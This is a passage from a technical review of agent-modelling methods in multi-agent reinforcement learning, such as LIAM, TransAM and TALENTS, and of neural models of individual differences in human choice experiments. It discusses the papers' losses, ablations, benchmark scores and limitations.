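MeLIBA learned this strategy with a single number for each part of the embedding. The permanent number separated the three types within the first few rounds, and the temporary number tracked how many swerves had occurred. When the researchers removed the temporary part and the decoder's memory, the player failed because the decoder could no longer represent an opponent whose moves depend on the past. In a version that kept both parts but not the network's layered structure, the permanent number also held some of the swerve count, but the player still solved the game. RL², a recurrent network trained on rewards alone, solved it too. Rewards therefore did not show which player's embedding kept the opponent's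 type separate from the swerve count.

In a second game, Treasure Hunt, two agents collect coloured coins and carry them to matching banks. Two of the three possible partners collect one colour each, and the third alternates between colours. The player does best by working out what its partner will collect and collecting the other coins. MeLIBA earned 10.1 points, RL² 7.7, and a policy that could not adapt 1.3. A logistic regression predicted the partner's type accurately from MeLIBA's embedding but only to some extent from RL²'s memory, so in this game the method with the better embedding also earned the higher reward.

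The version without a temporary part earned 10.0, even though its model was wrong for the partner that alternates. Zintgraf and colleagues explain that this version can store the last coin the partner collected along with the partner's type, which is enough to predict the partner until it picks up another coin. The part meant to be permanent then holds temporary information, but the player loses almost nothing as a result.

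### LIAM: learning from the player's own view

MeLIBA assumes that the player can see the full state and everyone's actions. Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht (2021), in *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, drop that assumption. In their method, Local Information Agent Modelling or LIAM, the player uses the other agents' records only during training. Each training step works as follows:

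1. The player receives an observation oₜ. A recurrent encoder computes the embedding zₜ from the player's own observations and past actions in that episode.
2. The policy takes oₜ and zₜ and chooses an action.
3. The decoder takes only zₜ and reconstructs what the other agents observe at that moment and what they do.
4. The reconstruction error trains the encoder and decoder. Rewards train the policy, but not the encoder.

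After training, the researchers discard the decoder, and the player no longer needs anyone else's records. If o′ and a′ are the other agents' observations and actions, and H is the length of the episode, the loss is

L = (1/H) Σₜ [(ô(zₜ) − o′ₜ)² − log π̂(a′ₜ | zₜ)]

Here ô and π̂ are the two outputs of the decoder. The encoder is deterministic, and the loss has no KL term.

The decoder has to reproduce the other agents' current observations, so the embedding has to include information that is not part of any agent's type. This can be useful, as in the game double speaker-listener. Two agents must each go to the landmark of their own colour, but each can see only the other's colour, so they have to send each other messages. A player's colour appears in its partner's observation, so the player has to work out its own colour to reconstruct that observation.

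In one episode, the player was red. The decoder's outputs for the three colours were about equal at the start, but by step 7 they favoured blue, and the player headed towards the blue landmark. After about ten exchanges the outputs favoured red, and the player turned round. The player had sent several different messages and observed how its partner moved in response, which presumably revealed what the partner meant by each message. Across many episodes, the decoder identified both the player's colour and the partner's actions with more than 90 per cent accuracy after ten steps.

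The second environment is level-based foraging, in which two agents collect food on a 20 × 20 grid. Every agent and food item has a level, and agents next to an item can collect it only if their levels add up to at least the item's. The player sees four squares in each direction. In the third environment, three predators chase the player, who is the prey. The player gains a point if only one predator catches it and loses a point if two or more do. The reconstructed actions were less accurate in these two environments because the other agents were often out of sight.

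Papoudakis and colleagues trained the player with ten fixed policies for the other agents in each environment and compared average rewards over five training runs. The upper reference was an encoder that receives the other agents' records during play as well as training, and the lower reference was a recurrent policy with no agent model. LIAM's rewards were closer to the upper reference than to the lower one in all three environments.

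Three other methods earned less than LIAM overall. One learned to predict only the player's own observations and rewards. Another used a contrastive loss to match the player's record with the other agents' records from the same episode. The third was a classifier trained to identify which of the ten policies the player was facing. Its rewards came close to LIAM's in the speaker-listener game, where the policies differ in the messages they use for each colour, but it could not tell the policies apart in the other two environments. With 100 combinations of message and movement policies, it fell well behind LIAM even in the speaker-listener game. Only the classifier was trained directly to identify the agent's type, so its lower rewards are a first sign that identifying the type and playing well are different tasks.

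The researchers also removed parts of LIAM one at a time in the speaker-listener game. Rewards fell significantly when the decoder reconstructed only observations or only actions, and when the encoder received only observations or only actions. Rewards were lowest when the decoder reconstructed the player's own next observation and action, so the benefit does not come from just any extra prediction task. A variational version also did worse. Papoudakis and colleagues think its KL term removed too much information, and they found no important benefit from adjusting the term's weight. ToMnet's embeddings became interpretable only with such a penalty, but no agent had to use them to earn rewards.

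In a t-SNE plot of the speaker-listener embeddings, most episodes in a cluster involve the same partner policy, but each policy appears in several clusters. The researchers suspect that the clusters also reflect the player's colour and the partner's message. An algorithm that counted clusters would therefore overestimate the number of types.

The main comparison does not show how LIAM handles unfamiliar policies, because LIAM was tested with the same ten policies it had trained with. The method also requires that the other agents' actions affect what the player observes. Otherwise, as Papoudakis and colleagues note, the encoder can learn only an average over the possible agents.

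### What a transformer adds

A recurrent encoder folds each new step into a memory of fixed size, so a revealing moment early in the episode can fade. Wallace, Siddique and Cao (2025), in *TransAM*, replace this encoder with a transformer. Each time step enters as three tokens, one each for the player's last reward, its last action and its current observation. In every layer, an attention step then replaces each token with a weighted average over all the tokens in the window:

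Z = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The matrices Q, K and V are linear transformations of the tokens, and d is the length of a token's vector. The product QKᵀ gives a score for how well each pair of tokens matches, and the softmax turns these scores into weights. An event near the start of the window can therefore affect the current embedding directly. The policy receives the output for the latest observation. As in LIAM, a decoder reconstructs the other agents' observations and actions only during training.

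Wallace and colleagues compared the methods in four environments: predator–prey, foraging, a task in which three agents must cover three landmarks, and a simple layout of Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and serve soup. TransAM's rewards matched or exceeded those of an "oracle" player with full access to the other agents' observations and actions, and LIAM performed similarly to TransAM. The difference was clearer in predicting actions, where TransAM was more accurate than every other method in the two cooperative tasks but did relatively poorly in foraging.

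The oracle receives information about what the other agents are doing, while the encoder has to infer it, so any advantage over the oracle must come from something other than extra information about them. A compact summary may be easier to learn from than a long list of raw observations, or the difference may be chance variation over five training runs.

The ablations, on the landmark task, show how loosely prediction and reward are connected.

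| Version of TransAM | Reward | Accuracy in predicting others' actions |
|---|---|---|
| Full | −48.76 | 85.7% |
| One combined token per time step | −48.94 | 78.7% |
| Decoder predicts actions only | −49.93 | 72.1% |
| Average over the window instead of latest embedding | −49.37 | 61.7% |

The full version predicts actions most accurately and earns the highest reward, but averaging over the window lowers accuracy by 24 points and reward by only about 1 per cent. The version with the lowest reward predicts actions better than the averaged one. Two other methods in the comparison, which train the encoder to imitate the other agents, predicted actions better than LIAM but earned significantly less reward. Wallace and colleagues see a trade-off between modelling others and maximising reward, but suggest that it is weaker in purely cooperative tasks.

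They also show that TransAM's predictions improve during an episode as its cumulative reward rises. This is weaker evidence, since in most games cumulative reward rises over an episode whether or not the player learns anything about the other players.

### Compressing what others are doing

LIAM and TransAM put no explicit limit on what the embedding retains. IBORM, the method in *Information-Bottleneck-Based Behavior Representation Learning for Multi-agent Reinforcement learning* (Jin, Wei and colleagues, 2021), limits this with an information bottleneck of the kind used in ToMnet. The task is for three to seven agents to reach an equal number of targets in a 15-by-15-metre area as quickly as possible. At each step, every agent selects a target and moves one metre towards it. If two agents head for the same target, one of them is wasting time, so each agent needs to know what the others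 have selected.

For each of the other agents, the encoder receives the positions of the targets and that agent's current and previous positions. It compresses these into 16 numbers, from which a classifier predicts the selected target. Let x be the input, z the 16 numbers and a the selection. The loss is

L = E[−log p̂(a | z)] + λ₁ L_RL + λ₂ I(x; z) − λ₃ I(z; a)

The first term is the classifier's error, and L_RL is the error in estimating future rewards. The λ₂ term penalises information about positions, and the λ₃ term rewards information about the selection. Two successive positions show which way an agent is heading, which nearly determines the target it has selected unless two targets lie in the same direction. The encoder can then discard the exact coordinates, apart from whatever it needs to estimate future rewards. Unlike LIAM's encoder, this one also learns from rewards.

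The compression differs from ToMnet's in a way that weakens it. A separately trained network, T, estimates each information term as

I(x; z) ≥ E[T(x, z)] − log E′[exp T(x, z)]

where E averages over matching pairs and E′ over pairs drawn independently. This estimate approaches the true value from below, whereas the KL penalty in a variational bottleneck bounds it from above. Pushing down a lower bound does not guarantee that the information itself falls. The encoder as described also lacks the noise that limits information in a variational encoder. In practice, the penalty probably discourages only what T can detect.

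Jin and colleagues tested the trained agents on 1,000 random arrangements for each number of agents. They compared IBORM with a version that predicts selections without the bottleneck and with an earlier method that learns about the other agents only through rewards.

| Agents | Rewards only | Prediction without bottleneck | IBORM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 98.2% | 98.9% | 99.3% |
| 4 | 97.8% | 96.9% | 98.1% |
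| 5 | 96.1% | 92.9% | 97.1% |
| 6 | 91.2% | 93.5% | 93.5% |
| 7 | 0.0% | 82.5% | 87.8% |

The bottleneck makes little difference with three agents, where the gap to the uncompressed version is four arrangements in a thousand, and no difference with six. With seven agents, the gap is 5.3 points, which is too large for the choice of arrangements to explain, although a new training run might change it. IBORM also learned faster as the number of agents grew. With six agents, setting either λ₂ or λ₃ to zero worsened performance, and training could fail altogether when λ₂ was too large.

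These results support the idea that compression helps agents coordinate. However, IBORM's 16 numbers describe what an agent is doing now rather than its type. All the agents share one policy, so they have no lasting differences to recover.

### Tracking an unfamiliar cook

LIAM keeps its encoder after training and discards its decoder. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents TALENTS, which does nearly the reverse. The paper's version of Overcooked has two recipes, three cooking stations and orders that expire, so partners can divide the work in many ways.

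The follow-up, *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*, describes the method in more detail. The method starts with recorded games between artificial cooks. A variational encoder takes 50 time steps of one cook's behaviour and returns a distribution over vectors of eight numbers, and the decoder predicts the cook's next 50 actions. Predicting this far ahead should encourage the encoder to capture what the cook is trying to do.

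The k-means algorithm then groups the embeddings into clusters. To choose the number of clusters, the researchers use the silhouette score. For each embedding, let a be its average distance to the others in its cluster and b its average distance to those in the nearest other cluster. The score is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

which is close to 1 for a well-separated embedding and close to 0 for one on a border. In one layout, the average score was highest with 11 clusters.

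To train the player, the researchers pick a cluster for each game, draw an embedding from it and let the decoder act as the partner. They tell the player which cluster its partner comes from, and the player learns which of its own actions to favour or avoid for each cluster.

During real play nobody supplies the cluster, so the player has to infer it. Passing the stranger's moves through the encoder would be the obvious way, but Li and colleagues found the resulting embeddings can be unreliable when the partner differs from the training data, especially if the partner is human. The player instead uses the decoder to compute how probable each cluster k makes the partner's latest action a. It then updates the cluster's weight wₖ in two steps:

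w̃ₖ = wₖ p(a | o, zₖ)^η / Σⱼ wⱼ p(a | o, zⱼ)^η

wₖ ← (1 − α) w̃ₖ + α/K

Here zₖ is an embedding drawn from cluster k, o is the current observation and K is the number of clusters. With η = 1 and α = 0, this is Bayes' rule applied to a list of types. Li and colleagues set η to 0.2, which reduces the influence of any single action, and α to 0.4, which spreads part of the weight equally across the clusters at every step. With 11 clusters, no weight can fall below 0.036, so a partner's change of strategy cannot leave the right cluster with zero weight, which could happen with the fixed lists.

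When the researchers replaced the partner halfway through a game, the player that used redistribution adjusted to the new one. With α = 0, the player stayed committed to the first partner's cluster and earned less in the second half.

With such a large α, earlier evidence also loses influence quickly. As long as the weights are fairly even, each update reduces that influence to 60 per cent of its previous value, so about 8 per cent remains after five updates. The leading cluster therefore mostly reflects the partner's last few actions, which makes it closer to MeLIBA's temporary state than to a lasting type.

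This update, called fixed share, has a mathematical guarantee that limits how much worse the player's predictions of the partner's actions can be than those of the best sequence of clusters. Li and colleagues take this to mean that with a truly novel partner, the player does no worse than the best response to the closest strategy from training, but the guarantee does not directly limit the loss in score.

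The next table gives average scores with 12 unfamiliar artificial partners. Like the agents used to train all three methods, these partners had learned with extra rewards or penalties for particular jobs, such as washing plates. GAMMA also trains with partners produced by a generative model, but does not divide them into clusters. The best-response player trains directly with the population.

| Layout | TALENTS | GAMMA | Best response |
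|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 842 | 574 | 470 |
| Hallway | 643 | 513 | 454 |
| Ring | 648 | 388 | 640 |
| Forced coordination | 57 | 48 | 79 |

TALENTS is clearly ahead in the first two layouts and practically level with the best-response player in the ring. It falls behind in forced coordination, where the layout fixes who does what. Li and colleagues suggest this is because its training included too many unhelpful partners with whom it could hardly score.

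The training population also mattered. When its agents differed only in their random starting points and amount of training, the best-response player's score in the ring fell from 640 to 289, while TALENTS' score fell only to 596. A varied population can evidently provide some of the same benefit as the clusters.

Both papers report the same experiment with 119 people recruited online. Each person played three four-minute games, one with each artificial partner, in one of three layouts. Teams with TALENTS scored significantly higher than teams with either alternative, although none of the training data came from people. Participants also rated TALENTS more fluent and trustworthy than the best-response player, but not significantly more so than GAMMA. The researchers excluded inactive players and careless survey answers, which left about 86 people in the comparison of scores and 64 in the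 ratings, judging by the reported statistics.

The artificial cooks were also slowed down, because they can act ten times a second and people can act only three or four times. People did better with TALENTS, but the experiment did not test whether the clusters correspond to human cooking styles.

### Does a higher reward mean a better embedding?

A reconstruction task can raise a player's rewards without teaching it to recognise others. It gives the encoder an error to learn from at every step, whereas rewards may be rare, and it can teach the encoder how the game works. Higher rewards, which researchers often treat as evidence of recognition, may therefore have another cause. Researchers can test for recognition directly by giving the player another agent's embedding and seeing whether it earns less, as Grover and colleagues did with their wrestlers.

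The experiments with TALENTS include a partial check of this kind. With a single cluster, the player has nothing to infer about its partner, and it scored 651 in the open layout. With 11 clusters it scored 866, about a third more, so distinguishing partners seems to have helped. But it scored 620 with four clusters and 649 with 16, no better than with one. If the 11 clusters were real types, splitting a few of them further should do little harm. The drop from 11 to 16 clusters suggests that the number of clusters also affects how well the player trains, for example because each cluster gets fewer games.

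Even perfect recognition of a partner's type is useful only if different types require different responses. Suppose two types are equally common. The right response to either scores 10 points, the wrong one scores 4, and a compromise scores 8 with both. A player that identifies the type with probability p and adapts scores 10p + 4(1 − p) on average, which exceeds 8 only when p is above two thirds. Below that, the compromise is better. If the compromise scored 10 with both types, recognizing the type would never improve the score.

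How long an agent observes its partner before classifying it can affect the score. *ReCollab* (2025) studies a cook that uses a language model to classify its partner after an initial period of observation. In a ring-shaped kitchen, accuracy rose from close to chance after 5 steps to almost perfect after 20, and the score rose with it, peaking at 20. With longer observation the score fell, because the cook spent more of the game coordinating badly.

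Rewarding a player for actions that help to identify its partner does not always improve its score. In preliminary tests in Li and colleagues' follow-up, PACE, which adds such a reward, averaged 313 points, compared with 344 for the best-response player and 606 for TALENTS. PACE was designed to adapt over several games, and the researchers think it could not identify its partner quickly enough within one.

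*Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) gives players their teammates' true actions as an input. For one learning method, this raised the average reward with new teammates from 8.10 to 9.01, but in new kitchen layouts the reward fell from 2.57 to −0.45. The player's difficulty in new layouts was evidently not due to a lack of accurate information about its teammate.

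Comparisons between methods are also fragile because most rest on three to five training runs and researchers choose their own partners. *JaxAHT* (2026) provides a common set of unfamiliar partners and a faster implementation, which can train 300 copies of LIAM on one graphics processor in about two hours. It divides the reward earned with each partner by an estimate of the highest reward possible with that partner, so that a weak partner does not lower the player's score. When methods had equal computing budgets and separately tuned settings, none was consistently best. Agent modelling, represented by LIAM and MeLIBA, helped mainly in tasks where partners take on distinct roles. This fits the example of the two types, since a partner's role largely determines the best response.

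An embedding can also form without any training signal for it. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) trained recurrent networks to play Overcooked using only rewards. Partners differed in how quickly they could prepare ingredients and serve soup, and the player could choose its partner's job. Linear probes could predict the partner's two speeds from the player's memory, and their accuracy increased as the game went on. The probes were much less accurate when the player could not choose its partner's job.

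This supports the idea that players learn about others when the knowledge is useful, but probes also worked fairly well on a player that had trained with only one partner and so had no reason to learn how partners differ. They worked better on that player than on the player without control. A slow partner leaves visible traces, such as soup waiting to be served, so a network that only remembers the state of the kitchen will carry some information about the partner. The probe may therefore be detecting the partner's effects on the kitchen instead of a model of the partner.

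Mon-Williams and colleagues fitted each probe on some games and tested it on others with the same 46 partners. Testing it on new partners would show whether the memory represents speed consistently or the probe had learned to recognise individual partners. In another experiment, the player could observe only its own square and what it was carrying. It delivered 9.43 soups per game with new partners, compared with 5.8 for a player trained with a single partner. The researchers conclude that this player also models its partners, but it could have learned a routine that works with most partners because it trained with varied ones.

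## Individual differences in human choice experiments

In most of the experiments so far, researchers built the agents and knew how they differed, but they don have that knowledge about people. Psychologists usually describe individual decision-makers by choosing a mathematical model of how people learn and estimating a few parameters for each person. Learned embeddings don't require choosing the right model in advance, but records of human choices are short, and researchers have no true parameters to check the embeddings against.

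### The two-armed bandit and its parameters

In a two-armed bandit task, a person repeatedly chooses between two buttons. Each button pays a reward with its own probability, which the person can discover only by trying. The standard model of this behaviour is Q-learning, which keeps an estimate Q of what each button pays. After a press of button a that brings a reward r of 1 or 0, the estimate becomes

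Q(a) ← (1 − α) Q(a) + αr

while the other button's estimate stays the same. The model then presses left with probability

P(left) = 1 / (1 + exp[−β(Q_left − Q_right) − κc])

where c is +1 if the last press was left and −1 if it was right. The learning rate α sets how fast new results replace old ones. The parameter β (unrelated to the bottleneck weight of the same name) sets how strongly the estimates influence the choice, and κ is the tendency to repeat the last press whether or not it paid.

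If a person with α = 0.3, β = 3 and κ = 0 starts with both estimates at 0.5 and presses left, the probability of pressing left again is 0.61 after a reward and 0.39 after no reward. With κ = 0.5, these probabilities rise to 0.72 and 0.51.

Researchers describe a real person by the parameter values that make that person's recorded presses most probable. They can then compare, for example, the average learning rates of patients and healthy volunteers. The estimates can be imprecise because different values may predict nearly the same behaviour. In the example, α = 0.9 with β = 1 gives exactly the same probabilities after the first press as the original values, so researchers can distinguish the two combinations only from later presses.

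A wrong model causes a more serious problem, because the search returns parameter values however badly the model fits. Suppose one person ignores rewards and another tends to switch buttons after winning. Q-learning cannot represent the second habit if β cannot be negative, so the best fit for both people may be β = 0, even though they behave differently. If the model lacks κ, it can only represent habitual repetition as a response to rewards.

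### Generating a network for each person

*Disentangled behavioral representations* (Dezfouli, Ashtiani and colleagues, 2019) replaced the hand-written model with a recurrent network that can learn how past presses and rewards affect choices. As in Grover and colleagues' imitation method, an embedding adapts one shared model to each person, but here it does so by generating a separate network for that person.

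An encoder reads a sequence of presses and rewards and returns an embedding z, which had two dimensions in their experiments. A decoder takes z and outputs every weight of a second recurrent network, which predicts each press from the earlier presses and rewards. The decoder is a hypernetwork, meaning a network that generates another network's weights. If the second network had ten memory cells, the two numbers in z would determine 440 weights. Because the same decoder generates the weights for every embedding, nearby embeddings give similar networks with their neurons in the same places. The poker networks whose weights Wang and colleagues could not usefully compress had no such common arrangement.

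The loss has three parts:

L = L_RE + λ₂ L_DIS + λ₃ L_SEP

The reconstruction loss, L_RE, is the negative log-probability of the actual presses, summed over each sequence and averaged over sequences. Unlike Grover and colleagues' encoder, this encoder reads the same presses that the second network has to predict, so it could copy some of them into z. Two 32-bit numbers can hold about a third of a 150-press sequence. Dezfouli and colleagues rely on the small number of dimensions to prevent this copying, and stop training when predictions for test sequences are best.

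The second part compares the embeddings of all the sequences with a unit Gaussian, p:

L_DIS = λ₁ MMD(q̂, p) + KL(g ‖ p)

Here q̂ is the collection of embeddings and g is a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how much two distributions differ by comparing the similarity of points within each distribution with the similarity of points across them. The KL term discourages correlated dimensions. For example, if both dimensions have unit variance and a correlation of 0.5, the KL term is 0.14 nats.

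Unlike ToMnet's KL penalty, which applies to each agent's code, L_DIS applies only to the embeddings as a group, so it does not directly limit how much z retains about any one sequence. It also cannot determine which way the axes should point, which is the ambiguity behind Locatello and colleagues' impossibility result.

### The separation loss

The third part is the main innovation. Let uₜ be the log-odds of pressing left at step t. If a small change in z₁ has the same effect on uₜ whatever the value of z₂, the two dimensions can be interpreted independently. The mixed second derivative, ∂²uₜ/∂z₁∂z₂, measures how much the effect of one dimension depends on the other. It is zero when uₜ is the sum of a function of z₁ and a function of z₂. Dezfouli and colleagues use log-odds because probabilities must lie between 0 and 1, so separate effects on them cannot always add up.

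Computing a second derivative for every press would be slow, so the loss first sums the log-odds over the sequence:

L_SEP = (1/N) Σₙ |∂²/∂z₁∂z₂ Σₜ uₜ|

where N is the number of sequences. This needs only one second derivative per sequence, but interactions with opposite signs can cancel. If the interaction is +1 on half the presses and −1 on the other half, the loss is zero. In their reply to the reviewers at NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that published the paper, Dezfouli and colleagues say the approximation works best when each dimension pushes the choice in the same direction throughout. The number of pairs of dimensions also grows quadratically, from one pair with two dimensions to 28 with eight.

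The separation loss can fix the direction of the axes, but not always. Suppose uₜ = g₁(z₁) + g₂(z₂), and rotate the axes by 45 degrees. The mixed derivative in the new coordinates is

(g₁″ − g₂″) / 2

where the double primes are second derivatives. If both effects are straight lines, this is zero and the loss does not distinguish the original axes from the rotated ones. It favours the original axes only if the effects curve differently. This condition probably holds in the simulated data below, because β cannot be negative and so cannot be a straight-line function of a bell-shaped z.

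Dezfouli and colleagues tested the method on 1,500 simulated Q-learning agents with different values of β and κ. Each agent made 150 presses, and 30 per cent of the agents were used as test data. One dimension of the embedding mainly reflected κ and the other mainly β. They then gave the generated networks the same sequence, which contained one reward, and varied one dimension at a time. The κ dimension changed the probability of repeating a press, and the β dimension changed the response to the reward. Without the separation loss, both dimensions mixed the two parameters.

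The reply to the reviewers adds six standard disentanglement scores, all of which improved with the separation loss. The mutual information gap rose from 0.11 to 0.29 out of a maximum of 1, while another score rose from 0.99 to 1. This large disagreement between the measures supports the researchers' decision to also show directly how each dimension relates to each parameter.

### Patients with depression and bipolar disorder

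The human data come from 34 people with depression, 33 with bipolar disorder and 34 healthy controls. Participants pressed a left or right key at their own pace for 40 seconds to win snacks. Each person completed 12 of these blocks, with different reward probabilities and a 12-second break between blocks. The encoder produced a separate embedding for each of the 1,212 blocks. It was trained on eight blocks per person, and the other four were used to decide when to stop training, so the study does not test the encoder on people outside the training data.

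The first dimension mostly affected the response to a reward, though only weakly. The second affected whether a person stayed with one key or switched. At low values, the generated network alternated between the keys when it played the game by itself. The networks also tended to switch keys after a reward, which conventional Q-learning would not predict. The two dimensions were less cleanly separated than in the simulation, since rewards had more influence on people who tended to switch.

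The bipolar group differed from the controls on the switching dimension (p < 0.001), and so did the depressed group, though less clearly (p < 0.05). The groups did not differ significantly on the reward dimension. Dezfouli and colleagues point out that the switching difference matches an earlier report of alternating behaviour in bipolar patients, but that report used the same dataset, so it is not independent confirmation.

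A significant difference between groups does not mean that the embedding can diagnose a person. If both groups had bell-shaped distributions with equal spread, a difference that just reached p = 0.001 in groups of this size would allow the best cutoff to classify about 66 per cent of people correctly, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The actual difference may be larger, but the groups clearly overlap, with some bipolar patients closer to the average control than to the average bipolar patient.

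Dezfouli and colleagues see this overlap as useful information about how people with the same diagnosis differ. When a reviewer suggested testing the method by classifying patients, they replied that psychiatric categories are "notoriously crude" and that they had used them only as a rough check. This is reasonable, since a method meant to improve on diagnoses should not have to reproduce them exactly. But it leaves little evidence about what the variation not captured by diagnosis means. The reward dimension, for example, could reflect a real difference between people that is shared across diagnoses, or something of no clinical interest.

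The NeurIPS reviews (2019) also identify gaps in the comparisons. One reviewer wanted the method tested without the hypernetwork and without each part of the loss. Another asked whether the method needed a recurrent network, and suggested summarising chunks of each sequence with principal component analysis, a simple linear method. A third pointed out that the simulated agents had two parameters and the embedding had two dimensions, whereas nobody knows the right number of dimensions for people.

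Dezfouli and colleagues answered that the supplement already showed results without the separation loss, and that the other loss terms were standard. They rejected the simpler encoder because linear models and more complex cognitive models had failed to capture the choices in the patient data. This argument is unconvincing because a model that predicts individual key presses poorly can still summarise a person usefully. The dimension that distinguished the groups mostly reflects how often people switch keys, and a simple count of switches might have distinguished them just as well.

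NeurIPS accepted the paper on the reviewers' unanimous recommendation but noted that it lacked comparisons with established methods, including cognitive models. The results therefore show that the method can find meaningful differences, but not that it finds more than the usual parameters capture.

### Compressing a learner's memory

*Cognitive Model Discovery via Disentangled RNNs* (Miller, Eckstein and colleagues, 2023) introduces DisRNN, a network that limits what a learner carries from one choice to the next. In Q-learning, this memory includes Q_left and Q_right, which change during the game, while α, β and κ describe the person and stay fixed. Dezfouli and colleagues compress what is fixed about a person into z and let the generated network use its memory freely, whereas Miller and colleagues compress the memory and leave the fixed part in the network's weights.

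A DisRNN has five memory variables, each with its own small network that updates it. At every step, a variable zₜ passes through a noisy channel:

z̃ₜ ~ N(m zₜ, σ²)

Training adjusts m and σ and minimises

L = −Σ log p̂(next choice) + λ Σ KL(N(m zₜ, σ²) ‖ N(0, 1))

where the second sum runs over all channels and time steps. As in ToMnet's bottleneck, a channel stays closed (m = 0 and σ = 1) unless the information it carries improves predictions enough. Similar channels limit the inputs to each update network, so a researcher can see which variables depend on the last choice, the last reward or one another.

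Miller and colleagues first trained a DisRNN on choices by a simulated Q-learner. Two of its five variables stayed open and closely followed Q_left and Q_right. Each changed only after a choice of the corresponding option, as in the formula. The second simulated agent tracked the average reward regardless of its choices and used it to adjust a separate preference for left or right. The DisRNN again recovered two variables and the dependence of one on the other, so it distinguished the two kinds of learner without being given either model.

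They then fitted separate networks to 20 rats. The best existing hand-written model for these rats has three components: quick reward-seeking, a slower tendency to repeat choices, and a very slow "gambler's fallacy". With a small penalty, DisRNNs predicted choices slightly better than this model and about as well as an ordinary recurrent network. For one rat, the number of memory variables rose from one to two to three as they lowered the penalty, so the count depends partly on how much accuracy a researcher will trade for simplicity. Still, a few variables seem to be enough in many cases. Ji-An (2024) reports that, across six reward-learning tasks, networks with one to four units often predict the choices of individual people and animals better than classical models do.

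Miller and colleagues caution that a DisRNN provides a hypothesis about how an animal decides, but the animal's brain may not work that way. Jain (2025) adds a constraint by fitting a DisRNN to mice's choices and dopamine signals together.

The separate networks give no common space in which to compare individuals, and Miller and colleagues leave such comparisons to future work. A later version in Google DeepMind's *disentangled rnns* software package fits one DisRNN to many subjects and gives each subject an embedding, following the approach of Dezfouli and colleagues. This combination would usefully describe both what people remember and how they differ in using it. However, the package demonstrates it on simulated individuals whose strategies vary along known parameters, which is a much easier test than real people.

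Limited data is another obstacle. Each simulated learner in Miller and colleagues' tests made 500,000 choices, but people in laboratory experiments usually make at most a few thousand. *Disentangling Interpretable Cognitive Variables That Support Human Generalization* (2025) addresses this by first training a DisRNN on simulated data from a hand-written model fitted to human behaviour, then continuing training on data from 41 people. The resulting variables matched the structure of the task. However, this brings back some dependence on a hand-written model, whose assumptions may persist after the second stage.

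### Predicting the same person in another condition

If an embedding describes how a person decides, it should help predict their behaviour in a situation the encoder has not seen. Higashi (2026) tests this in *Predicting human decision-making across task conditions via individuality transfer*, using a method similar to that of Dezfouli and colleagues. The encoder takes a person's behaviour in one condition as input, and the decoder generates a network that predicts the same person's behaviour in another. Training uses data from people who have done both conditions, after which the model can predict a new person's behaviour in the second condition from their behaviour in the first.

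In the main experiment, 81 people played a game with two or three successive choices. At each step, they saw a picture of an animal and pressed left or right, which led to one of two other pictures with probabilities of either 0.8 and 0.2 or 0.6 and 0.4. The last choice led to a reward or nothing. Higashi trained the method on 80 people at a time and tested it on the one left out, whereas the study of patients did not test it on people left out of training.

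The generated networks predicted choices better than Q-learning with parameters fitted to the same person in the other condition, whether the transfer was from two choices to three or from three to two. This comparison does not show how much the embedding helped, because a neural network may be a better model of this game than Q-learning. In a separate test within each condition, a network with no information about the individual also predicted choices better than Q-learning with average parameters. The advantage was about the same size in both tests (a generalised eta squared of 0.143 within conditions and 0.142 for the transfer between them).

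A second analysis provides better evidence that the embeddings contain information about how people differ. Higashi used each person's embedding to predict everyone else's choices, and the predictions became worse as the distance between the two people's embeddings increased. In the fitted model, each extra unit of distance raised the prediction error by about 19 per cent in the two-choice game and 37 per cent in the three-choice game. However, the experiment with ToMnet's shuffled embeddings showed that the wrong embedding can be worse than none. The most useful comparison would be with the same network given an average embedding, which would show how much knowing the individual improves predictions over knowing how people usually play.

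The generated networks also played the game. Their rate of choosing highly rewarding actions at the last step correlated with the human rate at 0.84 to 0.89, and their total rewards correlated with the human totals at 0.59 to 0.67. Each network played in the same environments as its human counterpart, so some of this agreement may come from blocks that were easier or harder for everyone.

Higashi did not use a separation loss because real traits may be correlated. For example, people who learn quickly may also follow their estimates more closely, so one dimension could represent both traits. When the trained encoder processed 1,000 simulated Q-learners, each dimension depended on both the learning rate and β, so a researcher cannot read either parameter from a single axis.

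In the second experiment, 60 people identified noisy images of handwritten digits. The images were easy or difficult, and the instructions emphasised speed or accuracy, which gives four conditions and 12 directions of transfer between them. Higashi's method was more accurate in all 12 than a network trained only on the person's own behaviour in the first condition. This comparison also favours the method, because it had learned from other people how behaviour changes in the second condition. More persuasively, the generated networks reproduced some personal patterns of error, such as one participant's difficulty with the digits 6 and 7.

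Higashi's original manuscript described these results as transfer between tasks. Reviewers objected that the two-choice and three-choice games, like the easy and difficult digits, are versions of the same task, and Higashi changed the wording to "task conditions". One reviewer asked how performance on a test of attention could predict performance on a test of memory for faces. Higashi answered that transfer requires the tasks to share some mental functions. The published experiments do not show how much they would need to share. In its assessment of the revised paper, the journal eLife called the methods solid but still asked for more comparisons with other models. The reviewers were largely satisfied with the final version.

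### The person or the session

Dezfouli and colleagues found that embeddings of two blocks by the same person were closer together than embeddings of blocks by different people. They expected this because one person's blocks come from the same decision-making system. But each person completed all 12 blocks within about ten minutes. Tiredness, mood or a misunderstanding of the instructions could last that long and make the blocks similar, even if the person would behave differently a week later.

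A simple model makes the problem clear. Suppose each embedding is the sum of a lasting personal component, a component specific to the session and random variation between blocks, with variances P, S and B. In each dimension, the average squared distances are:

| Pair of blocks | Average squared distance |
|---|---|
| Same person, same session | 2B |
| Same person, different sessions | 2(S + B) |
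| Different people | 2(P + S + B) |

The patient data provide only the first and third rows. If S and B are both 1 and P is zero, the distances are 2 and 4, so the embeddings pass the test even though they capture no lasting differences between people. Averaging a person's 12 blocks reduces the random variation but not the session component. A second session would provide the second row, and subtracting that row from the third would give 2P, the part due to lasting differences.

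The difference between patients and controls suggests that the switching dimension is not merely a product of the ten-minute session, since a diagnosis lasts much longer. But the difference could come from medication or a current episode of illness, either of which might change within months, rather than from a stable way of deciding. A clinician would want to know which of these explains it.

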